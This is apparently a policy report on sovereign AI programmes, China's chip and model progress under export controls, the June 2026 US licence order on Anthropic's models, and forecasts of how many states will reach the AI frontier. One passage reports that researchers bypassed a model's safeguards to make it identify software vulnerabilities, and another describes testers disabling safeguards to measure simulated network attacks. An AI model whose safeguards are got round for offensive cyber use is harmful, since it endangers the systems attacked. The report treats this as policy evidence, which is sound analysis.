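China's AI models still trail the best American ones and pass the parity test only because it allows a lag of about twelve months. They get partial credit for independence because Chinese developers could keep using the Nvidia chips they already have if deliveries stopped, whereas COMAC needs new foreign engines for every airliner it builds. But the leaders' compute is growing so fast that a fixed stock of chips would soon be too small for frontier training.

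### Did export controls slow China or spur it?

American controls both help and hurt Huawei. The ban on Nvidia's best chips helps by sending Huawei customers, who provide revenue and find faults in its software. The bans on lithography machines and foreign memory hurt by limiting the number and quality of the chips it can make. Without any controls, Huawei could have TSMC make much better chips for it, but it would have to compete with Nvidia for every sale.

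The harm has clearly been larger so far. Huawei cannot meet the demand it already has, so extra customers do little to raise its output. According to Epoch AI, its AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world. McGuire calculated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200 chips in 2026, China could not match their total computing power with a year of its own chip production until at least 2028 or 2029.

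The controls have probably strengthened China's determination, but they are not its only cause. The state funds began eight years before the October 2022 rules, and Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 in 2025, which also pushed customers towards Huawei. It is also hard to tell how much of Chinese developers' efficiency comes from the chip shortage. Scarcity gives them a strong reason to save compute, but an efficient developer would achieve even more with a larger supply. DeepSeek has repeatedly described access to compute as its biggest constraint.

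The controls have slowed Chinese models much less than Chinese chips, because smuggling, foreign data centres and legal sales supplied much of the missing hardware. A reasonable guess is that they have delayed model developers by months and chipmakers by years. This could change after 2030 if Huawei's stacked chips work and China builds its own advanced lithography machines. India eventually built the cryogenic engine that the United States had tried to deny it, but the engine's requirements did not change in the meantime, whereas Huawei has to catch up with Nvidia, which introduces a new generation of chips almost every year.

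## National AI programmes outside the United States and China

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign person use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company withdrew both models worldwide the same day. Earlier American controls on AI had mainly restricted chips and targeted China, whereas this one cut off a finished product and applied to allies as well. It shocked many of them, much as the US government's refusal to let France import large computers had shocked the French in 1966.

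### The licence order of June 2026

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds: a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

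The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Officials acted after researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, compared the result to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

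Rozenshtein notes that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. It had not traditionally treated the use of software on American servers as an export, and in January the House had passed a bill to extend the law to such use. The department's authority is therefore in doubt, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. But the order took effect within hours, and few courts could have stopped it in time.

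On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the controls, but only for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, as the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, while Mythos 5 went first to a group of American organisations. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing.

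Foreign customers lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 for 19 days after having it for only three, so the direct damage was probably small, but the precedent matters more. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that the government published no criteria, initially made no exceptions for allies and left most customers without any contractual remedy. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model to a small group of partners, and OpenAI did so.

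### What allied governments did

Politicians in Europe and Canada reacted strongly. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" (quoted in Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*). Governments changed their policies much less than such statements might suggest.

France acted fastest. On 16 June its prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced €655 million ($760 million) of new public investment in French AI, according to Arab News' *French spies drop AI giant Palantir over US overreliance fears* (2026). He also said the domestic intelligence agency would stop working with Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Kim (2026) adds in *Mythos Export Controls?* that a French firm, ChapsVision, would replace Palantir and that the government would adopt a model based on Mistral's technology. Maddyness reports that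 about a million civil servants will get an AI assistant. The new investment is about 1.5% of what OpenAI has committed to compute in 2026.

Most of the other measures that people now associate with the cutoff were already under way. Nine days before it, the European Commission announced a package that targets €422 billion of investment over ten years, though it had not settled how to pay for it (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Canada and Germany had agreed in February to cooperate more closely on AI (Government of Canada, 2026, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*). A survey of AI strategies on three continents, published before the letter reached Anthropic, found governments determined not to let the United States and China alone dictate the future (Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues,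 2026).

Some governments responded by moving closer to the United States. According to the G7 Research Group, leaders discussed access to frontier models at the G7 summit in France that June, and reports of an American-led "trusted partner" programme soon followed. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, although France had at first opposed joining. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also describes a tender that the Commission opened on 30 July for up to seven very large data centres ("gigafactories"). The tender offers up to €10 billion of public money, half the €20 billion envisaged in February 2025. In the first few weeks, then, the cutoff gave governments a stronger motive but had little visible effect on what most of them spent.

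### The sovereign AI index at mid-2026

By the end of June 2026, CNAS had counted 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries and the EU. About 40% of the countries had only one project. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) records 41 new projects in the first half of 2026, down from 51 in the previous half-year. These figures show little about the effect of the June order, because the period ended 18 days after it.

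Infrastructure, such as data centres and schemes that give researchers computing time, made up 80% of the new projects, up from 62% in the previous six months. Datasets made up 5%, leaving about 15% for models. The nuclear record suggests counting a programme as launched once a government funds a model trained from scratch. By that standard, most of these governments are still exploring.

About 40% of all the model projects train from scratch, the highest share so far, and the number of such models has roughly doubled each year. CNAS judges that every one of them is far behind the frontier. Around two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Parameter counts exaggerate the difference, since Kimi K3 uses only a small fraction of its parameters at a time, but they still show that most of the projects are modest.

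A modest model can still be useful. Switzerland trained one called Apertus from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. The adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout.

### Seven national efforts compared

The table covers the most serious programmes. The budget figures are not strictly comparable, because some cover one project and others a whole country's investment. India's budget and the rough size of South Korea's come from Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*, an investment research report, and are less reliable than the other figures.

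| State | Main model or developer | Money and computing power | Main foreign inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Several competing consortia | State budget of several billion dollars | American processors |
| France | Mistral Large 4 | €655 million of new public money, €3 billion raised by Mistral, 3,800 chips for its largest training run | Nvidia chips, Microsoft financing |
| Japan | Noetra | 44 investors, about 27,500 Nvidia chips planned | Nvidia chips |
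| India | Sarvam, 105 billion parameters | $1.1 billion national programme | American chips, Emirati capital |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon | About $148 billion invested at home and abroad since 2024 | American chips, on American conditions |
| Britain | Lumen Sovereign, in development | £2 billion for public computing, £500 million for companies | American chips and frontier models |
| Canada | Cohere | Partnership with Germany's Aleph Alpha | American chips |

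South Korea has the best record of producing models. Its government supports several competing groups of companies, which resembles Japan's successful approach to computers more than France's single champion. Epoch AI listed eight notable South Korean models for 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese ones, and four more South Korean models from the first half of 2026. Brookings considers this striking given the country's resources, but judges that the models are not as good as the best. South Korea is also a leading maker of high-bandwidth memory, so American chip designers depend on it in turn.

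France has the strongest single model, Mistral's Large 4, which is the only one in the table that might pass the twelve-month test. The best evidence of how far the others lag is CNAS's general judgement, which gives no figure in months.

Japan's main project, Noetra, is building models for robots and factories rather than a general chatbot. Its investors include MUFG Bank, and Sony and Honda are among the companies participating in its research. It plans to use about seven times as many chips as Mistral used for its largest training run. Noetra could succeed without making Japan a frontier-capable state, because a model can work well in factories without being good at everything else.

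India has 11 projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country, but its national AI programme costs less than 1% of what the United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested in AI. Sarvam's model is designed for Indian languages and for uses such as health and education. The Emirates spend largely on data centres and have an agreement with Washington for a campus that would draw five gigawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that, in return, the Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. The Emirates could probably afford a frontier developer, but the American government would decide whether that developer could get the chips it needed.

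Britain's public AI computing capacity grew about tenfold in the year after January 2025. The main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, still draws only about 5 megawatts, while OpenAI's computers drew nearly 400 times as much at the end of 2025. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the British company Cosine will train its Lumen Sovereign model on Isambard-AI with support from BT, HSBC and the defence company BAE.

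Canada's Cohere partnered with Aleph Alpha in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The partnership gives Cohere a base in Germany, Europe's largest economy, and Cohere's chief AI scientist reported strong interest from abroad after the June cutoff. But neither company had come close to the frontier on its own.

### Three ways to supply a national model

A government can offer its citizens a "national" AI service without having trained a model. How the supplier built the service determines which foreign company or government can interfere with it.

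Training a model from scratch gives the most control, because no foreign government can easily take the trained model away. The United States could still refuse to sell the chips for the next one.

Adapting an open-weight model is much cheaper than training one from scratch. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at a few million dollars. Among the projects in the CNAS index that disclose their starting point, most use a foreign model. Three-fifths of those models are American, and Meta's Llama is the most common. Chinese models have also spread to six countries, including Egypt, Singapore and the Emirates. A government that has stored the weights can keep using them, but it cannot make the original developer release a successor.

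The third method is to build a system that passes each task to other companies' models, as Fugu Ultra, from the Japanese company Sakana, does with American models. Such a system can perform very well because it uses the best models available, but it is also the most exposed to losing access to them. A system that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it on 12 June, along with everyone else. A high score from such a system is therefore poor evidence that its home country has a frontier developer.

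### A pooled developer

Several groups want governments to build one developer together. The 2025 memo *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues) argues that this would save money because the cost of training a model, unlike the cost of running it, does not rise with the number of users. It projects that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028. Seven countries would spend $46 billion in total if each paid for its own run, but less than $1 billion each if they shared one.

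They also think a partnership could attract enough researchers. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. But the figure includes people who left home for American companies long ago. They might have a reason to return, but the figure doesn't measure how many would.

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written just after the June cutoff, sets out a more detailed plan. The EU, Canada and Australia would form the core. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend too much on American protection. The project would cost about $500 billion over four years. More than half would buy roughly three million modern AI chips and the data centres to house them, which would need five to six gigawatts of power. Leicht still prefers access agreements with the United States where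 possible, and accepts that some readers will take the essay as proof that the idea could never work.

The two proposals differ so much in cost mainly because they count different things. The Oxford memo projects $20.6 billion for a leading computing cluster in 2028, but warns that this is not an annual budget. Leicht includes years of experiments, the AI coding agents researchers would use, and salaries. OpenAI's $50 billion for compute in 2026 alone suggests that Leicht's estimate is closer to the cost of staying at the frontier.

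The Oxford memo's timeline may also be too optimistic. It assumed five European gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, but the Commission did not open its tender until the end of July 2026.

### Does the Airbus model fit?

Both proposals cite Airbus as a precedent, and the Oxford memo takes part of its analysis from the paper *An Airbus for AI*. The comparison works best for finance. Governments would carry the early risk, as they did with Airbus's launch aid. Leicht wants them to own shares in the AI developer and sell some later. A country that left early would lose its stake, which would give it a reason to stay.

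The work itself would be harder to share. An AI model has no equivalent of the wings and fuselages in which Airbus's partners specialised. Countries could divide up the data centres, data collection and safety testing, but the researchers who design and train the model need to work closely together. The Oxford memo therefore proposes only a few main sites, fewer than there are members. Some governments would then be paying for a project that employed few of their citizens, which would make it easier for them to leave.

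Airbus's partners also agreed on what an airliner had to do, whereas members of an AI project would have to decide whether armed forces could use the model and whether to publish its weights. The Oxford memo leaves the terms of release to the founders, which is understandable in a proposal. But the partners in Quaero, a Franco-German search engine, split up over a smaller disagreement.

Dependence on American suppliers is probably the biggest problem. Airbus chose an American engine for its first airliner, and the US government let the manufacturer sell it. The Oxford memo acknowledges that its plan assumes continued access to chips sold mostly by American companies, but here the buyer would be a project meant to free its members from American control. Leicht expects the United States to pressure members through trade and security, and to offer some of them better terms if they leave.

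Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, telling governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" that conflicted with American expectations. The department may never have sent it, and the likely target was China's new AI cooperation organisation. But the same wording could easily cover an AI developer built with several countries' pooled resources.

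Finally, Airbus inherited engineers who had already built jet airliners. Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha have trained useful models, but none of them has reached the frontier, so Leicht thinks the project should hire their staff without keeping the companies' structures. The project would have to create a leading organisation from scratch and match rivals that improve every few months.

### AI latency

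A government could instead prepare to build a frontier model without building one, as Japan and Germany have done with nuclear technology. It would keep enough chips, electricity and researchers to start a large training run if foreign suppliers cut it off. The main argument for this is uncertainty about what to do. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that the right strategy depends on how fast AI improves and how much better the best models are than cheap alternatives. Where the right choice is unclear, governments can keep their options open and gather information.

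Falling costs also favour waiting. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After two years, it would fall to an eighth:

compute needed = compute needed today × 2^(−months ÷ 8)

A latent state could therefore build today's best model quite cheaply in 2028, but the leaders would have better models by then. Unlike a bomb, a model that took a year to finish would be out of date before anyone used it. The state would also have to keep buying new chips as its old ones aged.

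Its researchers would also need practice, because much of what they know isn't written down. A latent state would have to keep training fairly large models to stay ready, so latency would cost much more than the name suggests. Latency makes most sense for a country that already has other uses for the chips and staff. Noetra's cluster would give Japan some of this capacity, although it would have only about 1% as many chips as Leicht's project.

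### Assured access with local control

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that most states stop trying to match the frontier and instead negotiate guaranteed access to foreign models while keeping a fallback at home. The guarantees would include published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. As the fallback, each government would run open-weight or licensed models in its own data centres for hospitals, power grids and other essential services. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that these data centres would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Organisations would ideally use suppliers in both the United States and China, plus an open-weight model, and regularly practise switching between them.

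The fallback would be useful but clearly weaker. In July 2026 British and American government testers measured how well Kimi K3 could attack a simulated company network, a skill defenders also need to find weaknesses in their own systems. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference.

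A government also needs the hardware to run its fallback model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which most states could afford. They would have to download the weights in advance, because American officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models that summer.

The guarantees are harder to rely on. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Leicht argues that economic interests cannot reliably restrain the present American administration. If so, a written promise would offer little assurance either.

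Winter-Levy suggests that countries should make themselves harder to cut off by controlling something the United States needs. The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines, South Korea has memory chips and Japan has chipmaking materials. Brookings agrees that this mutual dependence gives everyone a reason for restraint, but warns that using it as a threat would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. Most of the countries in the CNAS index supply nothing comparable, so they would have to rely on larger allies to bargain for them.

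Local control does not depend on American promises in the same way, and it costs a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer would. Most governments can therefore justify it more easily than the other strategies, but they would still be using models that others trained.

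## How many states the record predicts

Most governments will probably settle for access to foreign models and some local control, but perhaps ten will keep funding a developer of their own. Earlier programmes give a rough idea of how many of those developers will reach the frontier.

### The programmes on one scale

The nuclear row leaves out the United States and includes the seven states that launched a programme and failed.

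| Programme | Goal | Working product | Parity | Independence | Survival | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nuclear weapons programmes | Fixed | 9 of 16 | 1 of 16 | Varied | 8 of 16 | About 7 for early successes, 17 for later ones |
| India's launchers | Fixed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 23 to a home-made cryogenic engine |
| South Korea's launchers | Fixed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 18 from the Russian contract to Nuri |
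| French computers | Moving | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | 9, then abandoned |
| Soviet-bloc computers | Moving | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | 3 to 8 before serial production |
| Brazilian computers | Moving | Yes | No | No | Partly | 15 of protection |
| Japanese mainframes | Moving | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 15 to 20 |
| Japanese memory chips | Moving | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 4 to 6 |
| Fifth Generation | Moving | Partly | No | Partly | No | 11 |
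| Airbus | Moving | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 29 to lead in orders |
| C919 | Moving | Yes | Partly | No | Too early | 14 to first delivery |
| Superjet and MC-21 | Moving | Partly | No | Partly | Too early | Over 5 to replace foreign parts |
| Kaveri | Moving | No | No | Partly | No | 37 so far |
| WS-10 and WS-15 | Moving | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | About 20 from the WS-15's first run |
| Chinese AI chips | Moving | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | 12 so far |
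| Chinese AI models | Moving | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Under 4 |

Thirteen of these programmes pursued technologies whose frontier was still moving. The usual result was a working product that trailed the leader's and contained foreign parts. Nine programmes fully achieved a working product, but only four (31%) reached parity, and only China's fighter engines became independent of foreign suppliers.

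The programmes that reached parity took between a few years and a few decades. Japan's chipmakers caught up with IBM in about four years, according to the man who ran their joint laboratory. Airbus took 29 years to win more orders than Boeing, and the French Treasury (DG Trésor) dates Airbus's first operating profit to 1991, 21 years after its founding. A government that starts in 2027 would have to match the fastest cases in the table to reach the frontier by the end of 2030.

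### Which features go with success

A fixed goal is the clearest advantage. About 56% of the follower states that started a nuclear weapons programme got the bomb, and 71% of those that worked seriously on a launcher reached orbit, compared with a 31% success rate for attempts to match a moving frontier. But some states with fixed goals still failed, including Iraq with its centrifuges and Brazil with its rocket.

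All four programmes that reached parity could also buy foreign technology. Japan had IBM's patents and American production equipment, Airbus had American engines, and Chinese AI developers had Nvidia chips, some smuggled. French nuclear power, which DG Trésor counts as a success, is another example. France's Atomic Energy Commission wanted to use its own reactor design, but the state electricity company, EDF, persuaded the government to choose an American one. France then built three quarters of its present nuclear capacity in ten years. Brazil is the counterexample, because its computer makers could import microprocessors and still stayed three to five years behind.

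Even this pattern could be chance. By a rough classification, eight of the 13 moving-frontier programmes had fairly free access to foreign technology, while the Soviet bloc's computers, Russia's airliners, the Indian and Chinese fighter engines and China's AI chips did not. If access made no difference, the probability that all four successes would fall among the eight is:

(8 × 7 × 6 × 5) ÷ (13 × 12 × 11 × 10) = about 10%

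The evidence for the other features is weaker still. Japan's mainframe makers and Airbus sold to foreign customers who could have bought elsewhere. Outside the French public sector, Plan Calcul's company sold mainly to French-speaking African countries and communist states, which had fewer alternatives. China's fighter engines are the exception, because they improved while serving mainly one air force. But that air force ordered hundreds of aircraft, and no government outside the United States and China is likely to buy AI on an equivalent scale.

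Competition between firms helped Japan, and it seems to be helping China's AI developers. According to DG Trésor, France learned the same lesson in electronics. It supported a single chip company, Sescosem, for years without success, then spread its money among several firms and got new chipmakers in the 1980s. But Brazil never caught up despite having more than 60 hardware makers, and Airbus caught up as one company. Airbus had to compete with Boeing for orders, and that competition may matter more than having a rival at home.

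Airbus is also the only clear success among the pooled efforts. Unidata and Quaero broke up within about two years, and the six countries of the Soviet bloc pooled their computer industries for two decades and stayed far behind.

A foreign refusal to supply technology can create political will, and one such refusal kept India working on its cryogenic engine for 23 years. France's computing plan also began with a refusal, but the government gave up after nine years, and Japan caught up with IBM without having been refused. The American licence order of June 2026 is therefore a good reason to expect more attempts at a national frontier model, but not to expect a higher success rate.

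### Do famous cases mislead?

A table of well-known cases may make success look too common, because people remember successes like Airbus and expensive failures like Concorde but tend to forget programmes that failed with little notice. The French Treasury's study is a useful check because it covers eight countries from 1945 to 2000 and mentions many programmes that few outsiders remember.

DG Trésor describes three French projects at length, Airbus, nuclear power and Plan Calcul, and two of them succeeded. The foreign programmes it covers more briefly did worse. It reports that West Germany's federal support for computers, nuclear power and civil aviation had little effect, and that British subsidies in the same fields had mixed results.

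Computing and electronics are probably the closest fields to AI. The study mentions six European attempts in them: Plan Calcul, Sescosem, the French components plan that followed it, West Germany's and Britain's support for computers, and Finland's support for information technology. Only Finland's, which helped Nokia, clearly reached the front of its field, so the success rate is one in six. Adding Japan and South Korea would raise it to three in eight. But the study classes those two as catching-up countries, a label that depends on their having succeeded, and it leaves out Brazil, India and the Soviet bloc.

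The table's 31% is therefore probably too high. Halving it is a reasonable correction, although six cases are too few to measure the bias.

The study also suggests that France's best-known successes are a poor guide to what a state can do in AI. France did best in defence, space, nuclear power and high-speed trains, where the state was the main customer and could pay more for the sake of sovereignty. A government could buy a national AI model for its ministries on the same terms. That would help the developer survive but would not make its model as good as the leading developer's.

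### Ten candidate programmes

Suppose ten programmes outside the United States and China try seriously to reach the frontier by the end of 2030. They might be the seven national efforts compared earlier, a pooled developer, and newcomers in Saudi Arabia and Brazil. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, lists both countries among the places with announced data centres of a gigawatt or more.

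The table of past programmes suggests that each newcomer's chance of success is between 5% and 30%. In the table, 31% of the moving-frontier programmes eventually reached parity, so 30% is a sensible upper figure. The 2030 deadline makes success much less likely. China is already at the frontier, so its AI models should not count as evidence about newcomers. Of the other 12 programmes, only Japan's memory-chip programme reached parity within about five years. That is a success rate of 8%, or 14% with Laplace's correction, and 10% is a convenient figure between them. Halving it to allow for forgotten failures missing from the table gives 5%.

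AI's own short record points to a similar figure. Eight states have tried to follow the United States, counting China and the seven countries compared earlier. China clearly passes the twelve-month test, and France may. China alone would give a success rate of 13%, though several of the other programmes started too recently to count as failures.

If each of ten programmes has a 10% chance of success, independent of the others, the probability that none succeeds is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The probability that exactly one succeeds is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 39%, which leaves 26% for two or more. The table repeats the calculation for other chances of success.

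| Chance for each programme | None succeeds | Exactly one | Two or more | Of which four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 32% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 35% | 39% | 26% | 1% |
| 30% | 3% | 12% | 85% | 35% |
| 5% or 30%, depending on shared conditions | 48% | 28% | 24% | 7% |

With ten programmes, raising each one's chance of success from 5% to 30% changes the most likely number of new frontier states from zero to three. The number of programmes matters less. Increasing it from ten to 15, with each at a 10% chance, raises the expected number of successes from 1 to 1.5.

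But the programmes are not really independent. Nearly all of them buy Nvidia's chips under American rules, so one US decision could stop most of them at once. A cheaper training method that everybody could copy would help them all. To allow for this, the last row of the table uses an 80% probability of hard conditions, in which each programme has a 5% chance of success, and a 20% probability of easy conditions, in which each has a 30% chance. The average chance is still 10%, but the probability of no successes rises from 35% to 48%, and the probability of four or more rises from about 1% to 7%. Both extremes become more likely because the programmes tend to succeed or fail together.

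### What could raise the number

All of this assumes that AI resembles the earlier technologies closely enough for their history to be a guide. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists the usual objections to doing so. The objections are that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, is developed largely by private organisations, and advances quickly and unpredictably.

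Most of these differences should lead more states to try or make them harder to stop, but the speed of AI development should make it harder for them to keep up. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful partly because of the differences it reveals. The differences here suggest using the nuclear success rate to forecast how many states will reproduce a past capability, but not how many will stay at the frontier.

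Open weights had no real equivalent in the earlier technologies. Drawings alone could not put a satellite into orbit, but anyone with enough chips can run Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as soon as the company releases it. This gives local researchers a strong model to study and distil, though it doesn't make their state frontier-capable. The help would end if China's developers stopped publishing their weights.

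A state could also steal AI technology that it cannot download. Hatz describes Toby Ord's study of how Soviet spies penetrated the American bomb project. Ord concludes that key ideas about AI would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind. A state that stole a finished model would gain its abilities at once, but would have to steal again or have a capable research team to get the next one. Theft therefore favours states that already have good developers.

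More efficient algorithms are probably the strongest reason to expect more states. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding that figure, according to 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

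A run of that size is within reach of many governments. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Japan's Noetra plans to have about 27,500 Nvidia chips. If they were only as fast as the H100, the run would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (27,500 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 9.1 million seconds, or 105 days

At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, it would cost about $140 million, less than a fifth of the public money France announced for AI in June 2026.

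The disclosure is less encouraging than it looks, because it covers only "most" models and because the final run is a small part of the work. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion, points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. At the same speed, the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could have finished a run of 10²⁶ operations in under three days. The company uses the rest of its computing time to serve customers, test ideas and generate training data, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

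A follower also has to know the efficient methods. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a developer whose methods are a year old needs 2.8 times as much compute as the leader to train the same model. China's developers have less compute than the American leaders but stay within months of them, so their methods can't be far behind. Mistral and the South Korean groups have not yet shown that their methods are as close.

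Finally, the leaders might slow down on purpose. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that each laboratory set limits it will not cross until it can better understand and monitor its models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. A six-week delay would let a follower close the gap by at most six weeks. A long pause would matter much more, because followers would have a fixed goal for as long as it lasted.

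### What could lower it

Total compute is still growing fast, even if single training runs are not. Europe 2031 estimates that the world's AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the start of 2026 and will have around 370 by 2031. To keep 1% of the total, a state would have to go from 0.3 gigawatts to 3.7. The same forecast has annual growth slowing from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of advanced lithography machines. Slower growth would eventually make it easier to keep up, but most of the slowdown would come too late to help by 2030.

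AI has begun to speed up the leaders' research, which is a more serious problem for followers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. It estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

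The difference between 1.4 and two is important. Suppose that a follower is seven months behind when the leader speeds up, and that the follower continues at the old pace. Once the first seven months have passed, the lag is:

lag after t months = t − (t − 7) ÷ acceleration

If the leader doubles its pace, the follower's lag grows to 12 months within 17 months and to 15.5 months within two years. If the leader speeds up by only 1.4 times, the lag after two years is 11.9 months, and the follower still just passes the test. China's average lag since 2023 has been seven months, so a lasting pace difference of this size could decide whether China remains a frontier-capable state.

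So far the followers seem to have sped up too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Chinese developers copied that idea and stayed close. They may find it harder to copy an acceleration that comes from AI models a company uses only internally. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

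Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why AI must speed up researchers' work much more than overall progress speeds up. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so better algorithms must account for the whole increase and arrive two to three times as fast. New algorithms come from researchers' work and from computing time for experiments. If both matter equally and only the work speeds up, it must speed up by the square of the desired increase, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12.

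A follower whose best model is a year older would get much less help. If the acceleration also compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year, according to Cotra. That is faster than any earlier catch-up, and a programme that began in 2027 would then be too late, however well its government ran it. This extrapolation is very uncertain, especially since METR's lowest estimate of the acceleration is only 10%. But the possibility makes it more likely that no newcomer arrives in time, and it adds a smaller chance that China drops out.

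Counting only public models also understates how far the followers lag. 机器之心 reports that an internal Anthropic model from September 2026 scored 181.8 on the company's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, and one from November scored 186.3. Anthropic's best public model in early December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Measuring against the internal models would therefore add at least two months to every follower's lag. China would probably still pass the twelve-month test, but a developer that barely passes it now would fail.

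### Comparison with published forecasts

Published forecasts count models or compute rather than states. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate that by the end of 2028 developers will have released between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and between 45 and 148 trained with more than 10²⁶. In April 2025 there were about 30 of the first and two of the second. They projected the world's total AI compute, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes as developers had done from 2017 to 2023.

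These totals rise quickly because the thresholds stay fixed while compute grows. When Kumar and Manning instead counted models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the median held steady at 14 to 16 models a year. The dozen or so developers in the United States and China could produce that many without any new state entering the field.

Their method also can't be used to predict whether the number of developers will grow, because they partly assumed that it would. They expected more companies to train at the largest scale, citing xAI, Inflection and Mistral as examples. But Microsoft had already hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, and xAI has since become part of SpaceX. If other companies' models have also needed less compute than people thought, fewer models will pass 10²⁶ operations than they forecast, even if many more are highly capable.

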